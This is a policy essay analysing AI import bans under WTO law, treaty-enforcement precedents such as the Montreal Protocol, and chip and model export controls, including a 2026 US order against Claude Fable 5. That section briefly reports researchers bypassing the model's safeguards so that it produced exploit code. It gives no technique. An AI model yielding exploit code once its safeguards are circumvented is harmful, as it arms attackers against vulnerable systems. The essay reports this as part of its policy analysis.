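A government that bans AI imports may have to defend the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The DeepSeek orders raise few problems there, because the WTO's main rules on equal treatment exempt what a government buys for its own use, and China has not joined the separate agreement on procurement. A ban on private sales would need an exception, because Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which covers goods, prohibits import bans. Trager and colleagues consider their proposed restrictions prima facie lawful, but in a dispute, the banning state would have to justify the ban once the complaining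 state had shown that it existed.

Article XX allows measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health", unless a government applies them in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or disguises protectionism. In *Brazil–Retreaded Tyres* (2007), the WTO's Appellate Body explained what this requires of an import ban. Brazil had banned imports of retreaded tyres because they wear out sooner than new ones. Discarded tyres collect rainwater, where mosquitoes that spread dengue breed, and they give off toxic smoke when they burn.

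The judges weighed the importance of Brazil's goal, how far the ban contributed to it and how much it restricted trade. They then considered whether a less restrictive measure would have protected Brazilians equally well. Because a ban restricts trade so severely, they required it to be capable of making a "material contribution" to the goal. A government can show this with figures or with reasoning supported by evidence, and it doesn't have to wait years for the results. Brazil passed this test because fewer imported tyres meant fewer waste tyres. It still lost, partly because it had exempted its South American trading partners for reasons unrelated to health. A certified state that exempted an ally's AI companies as a diplomatic favour could lose for the same reason.

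The contribution test is roughly a measure of how much harm a ban can remove, which depends on the ban's goal. In the earlier catastrophic-AI example, a well-enforced ban with no influence abroad removed 4.5 of 100 units of harm. If the government's goal is to prevent AI catastrophes, a panel might not consider that contribution material, though the Appellate Body never set a percentage. If the goal is to keep dangerous AI out of hospital equipment, the same ban removes 90% of the relevant harm.

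A ban on AI embedded in products should therefore pass the contribution test fairly easily if the government has evidence of the danger. The complaining state would then propose mandatory testing as a less restrictive alternative, and the government could reply that tests miss hidden faults. In *EC–Asbestos* (2001), the Appellate Body let France keep its asbestos ban because the proposed alternative, controlled use, would have left some workers exposed.

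The FCC's robot rule would be harder to defend under Article XX. It applies to foreign robots no matter how their home country regulates them. Digital Trends' *The US is trying to kick foreign robots out* reports that a new model must be assembled in the United States, with at least 65% of its components by value made there. The origin of a camera or network chip could affect security, but a wheel made in Norway poses no obvious risk. Some American robot makers have welcomed the rule as protection from cheaper Chinese competitors, and a state challenging the rule would surely cite their support.

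Refusing a product does little by itself to stop unsafe training abroad. If that is the ban's purpose, the government would have to show that the ban was likely to change how foreign companies trained their models. It would also have to show that it is allowed to protect people by putting pressure on conduct outside its territory.

The nearest precedent is *US–Shrimp* (1998). The United States refused shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. This was jurisdictional certification by a single state, and it concerned how foreign boats caught the shrimp, which were safe to eat. Similarly, a gearbox designed with the help of an uncertified model may work well. The Appellate Body accepted that a government may sometimes make market access depend on another country's policies. It didn't decide whether the exceptions stop at a state's borders, because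 the turtles migrated through American waters, which gave the United States a sufficient connection.

A state that fears an AI catastrophe has at least as good a connection to the lives it wants to protect, since they are at home. But its case would be harder in one respect, because the AI ban would have to be "necessary", while the turtle rule fell under an exception for natural resources, which requires only that a measure "relate to" conservation.

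The United States lost in 1998 because of how it ran the scheme. It had negotiated seriously with some countries but not with others, and it demanded essentially the same programme everywhere. It also refused shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if they came from uncertified countries, and refusing those shrimp did nothing to protect turtles. After the United States made its rules more flexible and tried to negotiate, the Appellate Body upheld the revised rules in 2001.

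The IAIO would avoid some of these mistakes because states would write its standards together. But Trager and colleagues also suggest that a small group of states might have to start the scheme, and an excluded government could then complain that it had no say. Their basic design also repeats the problem with the turtle-safe nets, since it shuts out a careful developer in an uncertified country. Supporters could answer that an inspector can look at a net, but only a competent local regulator can check how a company trained its model. That answer is reasonable for frontier developers but much weaker for the gearbox manufacturer, who has trained nothing. To be safe, the scheme would need to let individual companies prove that they met the standard, perhaps through direct inspection by the IAIO.

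Governments could also turn to GATT's security exception, Article XXI. It allows a state to take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, but only in listed circumstances such as "war or other emergency in international relations". The United States maintains that each state decides for itself whether the exception applies, but in *Russia–Traffic in Transit* (2019), a WTO panel held that it could judge whether there was an emergency. If there was, the measure needed only a plausible connection with the security interest. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine amounted to an emergency.

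For a ban on embedded Chinese AI, the plausible connection would be easy to show, because a government has an obvious reason to keep a rival's software out of its power grid. The emergency would be harder to show. In 2022 a panel found that American tensions with China over Hong Kong were not grave enough to justify a rule on labelling goods. After the DeepSeek order, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson complained of "overstretching" national security (Boston 25 News, *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*), and China would presumably argue the same before a panel.

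A ban on all uncertified countries fits the exception worse. A friendly state might lack a certificate because it had too few inspectors, and a shortage of inspectors isn't an emergency in international relations. The exception might cover a ban aimed at unsafe training in a hostile state during a real crisis. The government then wouldn't have to prove that the ban worked, because the standard is only plausibility.

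These rules cover goods such as robots and gearboxes. A chatbot running on foreign servers is probably a service. The WTO's agreement on services has similar exceptions, though a government's duties under that agreement depend partly on which sectors it promised to open.

A government that lost a WTO case might not have to lift its ban. The Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments. The United States appealed the Hong Kong ruling anyway, which left the ruling without legal force. The EU and China have joined a substitute appeal system with several other members, so China could challenge a European ban on its AI more effectively than an American ban.

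## Whether exclusion changes what other states do

An import ban could protect the hospitals in the earlier example by giving the developer's home government a reason to regulate, even if the ban stops nothing at the border. Suppose that government wants its other companies to keep selling abroad. To get a certificate, it starts licensing frontier training and requires every developer to guard against loss of control. If the rules work, the model never escapes, which protects hospitals from it both in the certified state and in countries that never imposed a ban.

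People who defend exclusion for its effect on other states' incentives can accept that it does little directly against the worst harms. Ideally, they would never have to impose the ban, because the threat would be enough. The economist Scott Barrett explains in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999) that if a threatened trade sanction is credible and large enough, no country cheats and the sanction is never used. This makes the incentive effect hard to measure, because an unused ban may have persuaded every government to comply or may have made no difference to any of them.

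### When a government would comply

A government will comply if the loss it expects from exclusion is greater than the cost of compliance plus the strategic advantage it would give up. Let M be what the country would lose if the certified states shut it out, and p the probability that they would do so if it refused to comply. Let C be the cost of complying, such as paying inspectors and delaying products. Let A be the strategic advantage, such as a military or technological lead that lighter rules help it to keep. Then the government complies if:

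pM > C + A

This assumes that compliance guarantees access. If there is a probability q that the certified states would shut the country out anyway, complying gains it less, and the condition becomes:

(p − q)M > C + A

In the following illustrative cases, M is 10 and C is 2.

| Situation | p | q | A | Loss avoided by complying | Cost of complying, C + A | Does it comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
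| Reliable ban, little strategic advantage | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 3 | Yes |
| Certified states rarely enforce the ban | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | No |
| Ban would probably continue anyway | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1 | 2 | 3 | No |
| Large strategic advantage | 0.9 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 10 | No |

The third case matters for bans based on nationality. The American order against DeepSeek rests partly on the Chinese government's power to demand data. Even if China licensed its AI developers as strictly as the IAIO wanted, the American government would still have that reason to exclude them. The order may protect federal agencies, but it gives China little reason to regulate frontier training. Trager and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with exports. They expect a certificate to be necessary but not sufficient for buying sensitive AI technology, because governments already restrict these exports for other reasons.

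Governments also give some losses more weight than others. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), Barrett describes how the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel in 2002 and kept them after losing at the WTO. The European Union then prepared tariffs on politically sensitive products, including citrus fruit from Florida, to begin in December 2003. Florida had been a battleground in the 2000 presidential election, and the next election was less than a year away. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start.

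The EU got the world's largest economy, the United States, to give up a tariff by making a threat it never carried out. But giving up a tariff is much easier than giving up a strategic technology. For AI, M would depend on whether the excluded companies had influence at home, and a government might not care much about a start-up that lost its foreign customers.

### Getting somebody to enforce the ban

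Each certified state has a reason to free-ride on the others' bans, because enforcing its own would make its software more expensive. Barrett points out that larger punishments generally hurt the punishers more, so they are less credible. He concludes that cooperation is often hardest to achieve where it would do the most good, because deterring free riders in those cases requires stiff penalties.

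Making enforcement a condition of certification is meant to stop certified states from quietly continuing to buy uncertified AI. Suppose refusing uncertified AI costs a certified state 2 units a year, and its companies earn 8 units a year in the other certified markets. The state would save 2 units by continuing to buy, but under the condition it would also lose the 8, so it is better off enforcing the ban.

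The calculation depends on what the state expects the others to do. If it thinks they will ignore its purchases, it won't expect to lose the 8 units. The other states could also lose their own certificates if they failed to punish a member for buying. But that risk gives each state a reason to enforce only if it expects enough of the others to enforce too.

Barrett compares joining a treaty backed by trade sanctions to a coordination game, in which each player wants to do what the others do. For example, if complying costs a country as much as losing access to six equally valuable markets, it will stay out when five countries have joined but join when seven have. Its joining then increases the pressure on the next outsider. The treaty can end up with nearly every country as a member, or with hardly any. A small founding group therefore needs another way to attract members until losing access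 to its markets would cost an outsider more than complying.

Trager and colleagues say that requiring states to write enforcement into domestic law has worked well in parts of shipping regulation. The International Maritime Organization, a UN agency, audits states but has no enforcement powers. If a state falls short of important standards, other countries' ports can turn away or detain its ships. Ships from compliant states can also face costly inspections and delays if they deal with non-compliant ports. This gives shipowners a reason to avoid those ports, and governments don't need the political will to impose a new punishment each time.

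A similar rule for AI would make a company lose customers if it used uncertified models. But it is much harder for a customs officer to find out which model helped design a gearbox than for a port inspector to find out where a ship has been.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for using trade restrictions to prevent a harm that doesn't arrive through trade. Under it, governments agreed in 1987 to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were common in refrigerators, air conditioners and industry. CFCs damage the ozone layer wherever they are released, so banning CFC imports did almost nothing to protect a country from emissions abroad.

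The treaty nevertheless included trade bans against states that didn't join. *Article 4*, as published by the UN Environment Programme, required members to ban imports of the main controlled substances from non-members as of January 1990, and exports to them as of January 1993. Members also had to list products that contained the substances and, unless they objected to the list, stop importing those products from non-members. They promised to discourage exports to non-members of technology for making or using the substances. A state that stayed out therefore risked losing customers for the CFCs it produced or suppliers of the CFCs it bought.

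A non-member could still trade if it had submitted data showing that it fully complied with the treaty's limits and the members found that it did. This exception kept q low in the compliance condition. A government that disliked joining treaties could keep its trade by complying without joining.

Barrett considers the trade bans the main reason that countries joined and complied. Members never had to impose them, because outsiders believed that they would. He thinks the threat was credible because the bans reduced leakage, the movement of production and use to countries outside a treaty. When only some countries cut CFC output, factories and customers can move to the others, and the cuts achieve less. Members therefore had their own reason to ban trade with non-members. A similar threat worked on Russia, which was already a member. When Russia said that it might not comply, the other members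 hinted that they would restrict its trade, and according to Barrett the hint was enough to make it comply.

AI companies could also move to avoid regulation. A certified state with its own AI developers would want to stop uncertified rivals from undercutting them, so its threat to exclude those rivals is fairly believable. A certified state with no AI industry has no developers to protect and would pay more for software if it excluded uncertified suppliers, so its threat depends much more on making enforcement a condition of the certificate.

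Trade bans were only part of why the Montreal Protocol worked. Barrett also credits its permanent limits and its treatment of developing countries, which had easier targets at first and received money to meet them. By July 2007, governments had contributed $2.27 billion to the Multilateral Fund that provided this money. Replacing CFCs cost little relative to the skin cancer deaths it would prevent, and CFC manufacturers were also best placed to develop and sell the replacements. Barrett calls these starting conditions unusually favourable.

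In the compliance condition, C was therefore small, and rich countries paid part of it for poorer ones. A was close to zero, because no government thought that CFCs would give it a decisive lead over a military rival. With both so low, even a modest threat could work. The protocol is good evidence that threatening market access can get governments to control a harm that crosses borders without trade, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens when A is large, as it might be for frontier AI.

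Barrett argues that sanctions are acceptable only against free riders, and that paying developing countries' costs helped to justify them. Trager and colleagues propose direct monitoring for states that want it. They also propose that the IAIO or another organisation help countries share safe AI technologies and their benefits. Such help might matter more to a country with no frontier developers than the threat of a ban on products it doesn't make.

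The 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change lacked a credible threat against countries that missed their targets. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But each country had to agree to its next limit, so it could hold out for a generous one and cancel the penalty. Barrett reports that Canada's emissions in 2005 were 30% above its target. The United States never ratified the treaty. The contrast with Montreal supports Barrett's case for enforcement, but cutting greenhouse gases is also far more expensive than replacing CFCs, and comparing these two treaties alone can't show how much each factor mattered.

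### Goods made with CFCs

The Montreal negotiators also considered a rule much like the proposed ban on goods whose supply chains use uncertified AI. Article 4 required members to decide by January 1994 whether they could ban products made with the main controlled substances but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. In 1993 the members concluded in UNEP's *Decision V/17* that a ban was "not feasible" at that stage. They asked their technical panel to review the question regularly, but never adopted a ban.

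An inspector can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but a clean circuit board looks much the same whatever solvent the factory used. AI use would probably be harder to trace than solvent use, because a factory uses a solvent at a known step and has to buy more when it runs out, whereas an engineer might ask a model for advice at any point in a project and leave no record. Certified states could ask suppliers to declare which models they had used, but a supplier could leave one out.

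The Montreal Protocol succeeded without the wider ban, so the IAIO might not need one either. It could begin by banning only AI that companies sell as a product or service. But narrowing the ban lowers M. A country that exports cars and medicines designed with AI, but sells hardly any AI, would lose very little.

For trade restrictions, AI could come to resemble climate change more than ozone depletion. Barrett notes that producing any good or service emits some greenhouse gas, and that calculating the emissions behind every traded product would be practically impossible. A climate treaty that aimed to stop leakage would need that information. As more industries use AI, a ban that covered only model sales would affect a smaller share of what an uncertified country earns from its models.

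Governments could avoid the tracing problem by penalising all of a country's exports, however its companies made them. Barrett says sanctions meant to coerce can be blunt in this way. But they also have to be severe, and severe punishments tend to be less credible. If other countries consider the underlying agreement unfair, they may retaliate and start a trade war.

### Climate clubs

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) tested a blunt penalty of this kind in an economic model. Club members commit to a minimum price on carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on imports from non-members, so customs officers only need to know which country a product comes from. The model, C-DICE, combines a model of the climate and economy with a model of how coalitions form. Each country compares the cost of cutting emissions with the damage from climate change and the cost of the tariff. A coalition is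 stable if its members have no reason to leave and outsiders have no reason to join.

Nordhaus found that without penalties on non-members, the only stable coalitions were those that cut emissions very little. But small trade penalties could support a large, stable coalition that cut emissions substantially. This is encouraging for certification because it suggests that the penalty need not be ruinous to work. A country might join to avoid a small tariff on all its exports, even though its own emissions cuts would bring it little benefit.

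Iverson (2024) extended the model to a club with two tiers. Countries in the second tier must set a carbon price at a fixed fraction of the first tier's average or face tariffs. The first tier then has more reason to raise its own price, because the second tier has to follow. In his results, the first tier consists of the United States and the EU. Global cuts are four and a half times what they would be if every country acted alone, but only a third of the efficient level. An AI club could be arranged in the same way, with countries that have frontier developers adopting strict rules first and the others accepting a lighter version. (Iverson revised his figures after correcting a calibration error, which is a reason not to lean too heavily on exact results from these models.)

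A carbon price is also much easier to verify than the quality of a regulator. Other governments can look up a tax rate, but they can't easily tell whether an inspector examined a training run carefully or just signed the form. The climate models include no military reason for a country to stay outside, so they leave out most of what A represents.

Countries that never join may also matter more for AI than for climate. Greenhouse gases add up, so a club that covers 80% of emissions can do a lot of good without the other 20%. But if one careless AI developer could cause a worldwide catastrophe, a club that included nearly every country might still face most of the danger. How much the holdouts mattered would depend on whether they had the chips and expertise to train a dangerous model.

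### Whether trade treaties are a fair comparison

To support conditional market access, Trager and colleagues cite a broader study of treaties by Hoffman and colleagues (2022), *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects*. The title gives reason to doubt any new treaty, but according to Trager and colleagues, the study suggests that an agreement is most likely to work if trade and finance laws are used to enforce it. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) describe the finding a little differently in their review of proposed treaties, *International Agreements on AI Safety*. They write that treaties have been more effective when they concern trade or finance and contain enforcement mechanisms.

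The difference in wording matters because a treaty about trade differs from a safety treaty that uses trade as a punishment. Suppose two countries agree to lower their tariffs on each other's goods. If one cheats, the other can raise its tariffs again, and the cheat loses what it signed the treaty to get. Outsiders never had the lower tariffs. Trade and finance treaties may succeed because members can withhold the benefits from everyone else.

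Certified states can't withhold the benefits of AI safety the way they can withhold market access. If they prevent an engineered pandemic, people in uncertified states don't catch the disease either. Barrett makes the same distinction between trade and climate. Trade is bilateral and agreements about it are easy to enforce, whereas every country benefits from a stable climate whether or not it helped pay for it. A good record for trade treaties therefore doesn't show that AI certification would work.

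The Montreal Protocol is more relevant evidence than trade treaties in general. Its members couldn't stop outsiders from benefiting from the ozone layer, but they could restrict trade in CFCs with them, and they made that trade conditional on helping to protect the ozone layer. The IAIO would similarly make access to markets conditional on AI safety. This evidence is limited because it comes mainly from one treaty, which had unusually favourable conditions.

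Governments also choose which agreements to enforce strictly. They may accept heavy penalties only for obligations they already intended to meet, and an agreement with penalties would then look effective even if the penalties changed nothing. Countries usually comply with treaties, and Barrett mentions the similar explanation that they may sign only what they would have been happy to do anyway.

Penalties can also weaken a treaty's requirements, Barrett warns, because governments may water them down so that nobody has to face the penalty. National regulators would help write the IAIO's standards, and their governments would have a motive to keep those standards low, since failing to meet them could close foreign markets to their countries' companies. If the IAIO certified nearly every country, that could mean either that it had persuaded governments to regulate well or that its standards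 were low.

### A member that broke the rules

The Montreal Protocol later had a problem that a ban on trade with non-members could not solve. The treaty required countries to end CFC production by 2010, but the concentration of one of the chemicals, CFC-11, began to fall more slowly after 2012, which suggested that emissions had risen. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) traced much of the increase to eastern China. They used air measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, together with models of how the atmosphere carries gases, to work out where the CFC-11 had come from.

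Rigby and colleagues estimated that eastern mainland China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 per year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take 3,000 tonnes. The increase came mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei and made up at least 40–60% of the global rise. They concluded that new production was the likely cause. Earlier investigations had suggested that Chinese foam manufacturers were still using CFC-11, and Chinese authorities had recently closed some illegal plants, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*. By 2019, emissions from eastern China had fallen back to their pre-2013 level.

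China belonged to the treaty throughout, so the bans on trade with non-members didn't apply to it. The emissions show that a government can join an agreement and still fail to control its factories, though they don't show that the Chinese government approved of the production. A certified AI regulator could likewise miss a developer that ignored its licence, so the IAIO would have to keep checking whether regulators enforce their rules.

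Scientists in South Korea and Japan could detect the violation without access to China because it released a distinctive gas, which a secret training run doesn't. If the IAIO can't detect violations, the threat of exclusion is much weaker, even if every member is willing to enforce it. For example, if there is a 90% chance that members would punish a violation they knew about, but only a 50% chance that they would find out, then p, the chance that a violation is punished, is 0.45.

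Several years of illegal emissions don't appear to have delayed the ozone layer's recovery by much, but a frontier AI developer that evaded its regulator for as long could cause a catastrophe before anyone noticed the violation.

### What happened after aviation bans

Governments sometimes fix their aviation oversight while their airlines are under restrictions. India returned to Category 1 about fifteen months after the FAA downgraded it. In the compliance condition, C was modest, because a government can fix a shortage of inspectors by hiring and training people. A was negligible, and M could grow as long as the airlines wanted to expand.

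It is harder to tell how much the downgrade contributed. The Indian authorities had resolved ICAO's two Significant Safety Concerns before the FAA announced its rating, and they might have hired the inspectors anyway. But fear of an American downgrade may have encouraged those earlier fixes, so counting only what happened after the downgrade could miss part of the threat's effect.

Kyrgyzstan took twenty years to get its airlines off the European list. If its government expected little business in Europe, it had less reason to hurry than an Indian government with airlines waiting to expand. The FAA's influence is limited in the same way, since a downgrade would hardly affect the countries it leaves off its list for lack of American business.

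Russia is an example of a high q. The United States closed its airspace to Russian aircraft in March 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine, a month before the FAA downgraded Russia. Better Russian inspections would not have reopened American airports to Russian airlines. The downgrade may have been a fair judgment of Russian oversight, but it gave Russia little reason to improve.

A government doesn't always maintain good oversight just because its airlines could lose access. Costa Rica's ICAO score fell by almost 28 percentage points between 2017 and 2025, although the FAA could restrict Costa Rican airlines if the country's oversight fell below ICAO standards. One country's decline doesn't prove that the threat is useless, since other regulators might have declined further without it.

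A further difficulty is that exempting individual companies reduces the pressure on their government. When the European Commission exempts a careful airline from a national ban, it gives airlines a reason to improve and avoids punishing one for its government's failures. But it also reduces the government's loss from the ban, especially if the exempted airline is the one that matters most to it. Similarly, letting individual AI developers prove that they met the IAIO's standards would make the scheme fairer and easier to defend at the WTO, but it would take some of the pressure off their government.

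### Laws that governments don't enforce

A country can change its law without reducing harm. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) therefore assesses both whether a country has adopted its recommendations on money laundering and whether the authorities carry them out effectively, which inspectors judge against 11 "immediate outcomes". The FATF places countries with weak measures on a "grey" or "black" list, which Trager and colleagues compare to refusing a certificate.

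A government that wants to get off such a list can pass a law fairly quickly, but training investigators and winning cases takes longer. Even a country that prosecutes more people may not have less money laundering, because criminals hide what they launder. The FATF's outcomes are better evidence than the laws a country has passed, but they still rely on inspectors' judgments about a crime that nobody can measure directly. AI catastrophes pose a similar problem, because a country that has never had one may have avoided it through excellent regulation or through luck.

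In the catastrophic-AI case calculated earlier, 95 of 100 units of harm arrived without trade, and the ban alone removed 4.5 units. Suppose exclusion persuades governments responsible for half of those 95 units to adopt the IAIO's rules. If the rules prevent 40% of the harm in those countries, r is 0.2 and the total harm avoided is 23.5 units. If the governments pass the same laws but enforce them poorly and prevent only 10%, r is 0.05 and the total is about 9. An IAIO that checked only the laws would certify those governments in both cases.

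## Controlling AI where it is made

Accidents inside laboratories, pathogens designed with AI and attacks with stolen weights all require somebody to have trained a dangerous model first. Some people therefore argue that a country can protect itself from harm that doesn't arrive through trade only if somebody controls AI where it is made. A company that can't get enough chips to train a frontier model, for example, can't lose control of one, even if its government doesn't care about access to foreign markets.

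The 2023 proposal already includes a control at the source, because certified states could refuse to export chips and other inputs to uncertified ones. Like an import ban, this gives the other government a reason to regulate. Unlike an import ban, it can reduce dangerous training even if that government does nothing, because its developers still lack the chips. Let d be the share of S, the harm that arrives without trade, that disappears for this reason and that better foreign rules would not have prevented anyway. The earlier formula becomes:

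harm avoided = eT + (r + d)S

In the catastrophic-AI case, an import ban that changed nothing abroad avoided 4.5 of 100 units of harm. If denying chips also prevented a fifth of the harm that doesn't arrive through trade, the total avoided would be 23.5 units.

Denying chips works only against developers who depend on certified states for them. It doesn't prevent an accident at a licensed laboratory in a certified state, and it does little about models that already exist. A criminal group could run Kimi K3 on about 18 chips, so an embargo that stopped 99.9% of shipments might prevent large training runs and still leave the group with enough chips.

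### How well chip controls hold

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. It did this to stay ahead of a rival, not because China had failed a safety audit, but the restrictions still test whether a government can keep chips from a determined buyer.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought AI chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, but indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000. Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. In 2024–25 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of these exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation, identifies direct purchases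 by Chinese universities and research institutes as another likely route.

Governments depend on sellers to check their customers, but sellers have little reason to do so carefully. Nvidia says it had stopped doing business by summer 2025 with Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company that American officials suspected of supplying China. Over the next eight months, Megaspeed still received more than $800 million of technology containing Nvidia chips, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*. About three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees worked on export compliance. Megaspeed says it takes export law seriously and that recent reports about it lack verifiable evidence, according to Scripps News' *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*.

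Chinese companies could also use the chips without importing them. American rules stopped them from buying the best chips but appeared to let them rent time on the same chips in Malaysia or Singapore (*BIS Buys a New Toaster*, The National Law Review, 2026). *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

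The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since tried to stop this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to BIS (2026), the rule brings the controls on remote access closer to those on shipping chips. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a foreign data centre will give companies based in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, more computing power than about 758 H100s. They must ask the data centre who its customers are, and if it won't tell them, BIS presumes that they know the answer.

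The rule also requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned recipients, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It covers chips already installed abroad if their owner later rents them to Chinese companies, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). But it doesn't cover data centres inside the United States. A court may also strike it down. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and it had asked Congress for new powers over remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

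A customer who stayed just under the limit could still train a fairly capable model. At 40% of peak speed, 757 H100s would complete 10^24 operations in about 39 days. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring a licence at that level. The same chips would need more than ten years to complete 10^26 operations. If companies obey the rule, it should prevent the largest training runs on rented chips, but not every run that the IAIO would want licensed.

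More efficient training will gradually weaken any limit of this kind. The computation needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by about two-thirds a year, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). If this continues, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^24 in a little over four years, and the customer with 757 chips could then train it in 39 days. A model that can help design a pathogen will still be dangerous then, even though the leading companies will have better ones. Chip controls give other countries time to prepare defences, and how much protection they provide depends on how those countries use it.

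The exporting government may also relax its own controls. In January 2026 BIS began considering individual applications to sell China chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that this could allow exports of up to a million chips, more than Epoch AI's central estimate of the number smugglers had delivered.

The controls still seem to have held China back. No Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 had used 10^26 operations in training, and the largest had used about a fifth of that, according to ChinaTalk (2026). A developer would need about 32,500 H100s to reach 10^26 in 90 days, which is 5% of the chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought in. China therefore probably has enough chips for such a run, but many companies compete for them and also need them to serve customers. ChinaTalk's comparison covers only released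 models, so a company could have trained a larger one without releasing it.

### The American order against Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to finished models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

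On 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from providing either model to foreign nationals without a licence. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, this was the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

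The government acted after Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards, prompting the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the finding was narrow and that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all of them, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. The government's side is harder to judge because, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), the technical details of the claim were still unclear in late July.

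The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that Anthropic says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests.

The legal basis for the order is doubtful. American law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, but someone who types a question into a model on an American server receives only an answer, not the software. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June. Rasser wants Congress to replace such orders with an agency that reviews models' security, has proper emergency powers and could eventually recognise allied governments' reviews.

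The order shows how fast a producing state can act. The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and by that night nobody in any country could use either model. Importing states would have needed separate bans to do the same, and an attacker in a state without a ban could have kept using the models. The order worked because Anthropic had kept control of the weights. It would not have stopped people from using a model that thousands had already downloaded. The order also cut off foreign hospitals and security teams whose governments had no say in the decision.

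### China's draft controls on model weights

On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. A developer would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights and source code, if the model meets any one of these conditions:

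- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it is at a "global leading" level, which means the world's top ten in public evaluations of qualities such as performance, usage, safety or training efficiency.

The second condition matters most for now. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, exceed it, while none is known to have reached the first. ChinaTalk notes that developers could evade the second condition by building slightly smaller models. The third is so vague that it could cover a model that ranks highly on a single narrow measure.

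Other entries depend on a model's training data or use. Companies could not export models trained on what China calls "core data", according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm. They also could not export certain AI tools that write malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

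The draft exempts technology that is already public, and the government plans automatic licences for some open-source exports, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Foreign customers could still use restricted models through apps and websites. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption for public technology gives companies a reason to release their largest models before the rules become final, which is the opposite of what a safety regulator would want.

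The consultation closed on 15 November, but on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the new list as a proposal. Since 16 October, however, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, and they must do so until the final list takes effect.

China's commerce ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. ChinaTalk also sees an effort to protect Chinese companies' intellectual property. The motive will affect how much safety the licences provide. An official who mainly wants to protect trade secrets might refuse to license a harmless model with a clever design and approve a dangerous one with nothing new in it.

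The controls that producing states adopted or proposed in 2026 would affect the main non-trade paths as follows:

| Non-trade path | Denying chips | The Fable 5 order | China's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident during training or internal deployment | Less likely where developers lack chips | No effect | No effect |
| Attacker abroad using a developer's online service | No effect on existing models | Blocked while the order lasted | No effect, because online services are exempt |
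| Attacker running downloaded weights | Little effect, because running a model takes few chips | No effect | Blocked only if officials refuse a licence before release |
| Thief copying weights | Might limit how widely the thief can run them | No effect | No effect |

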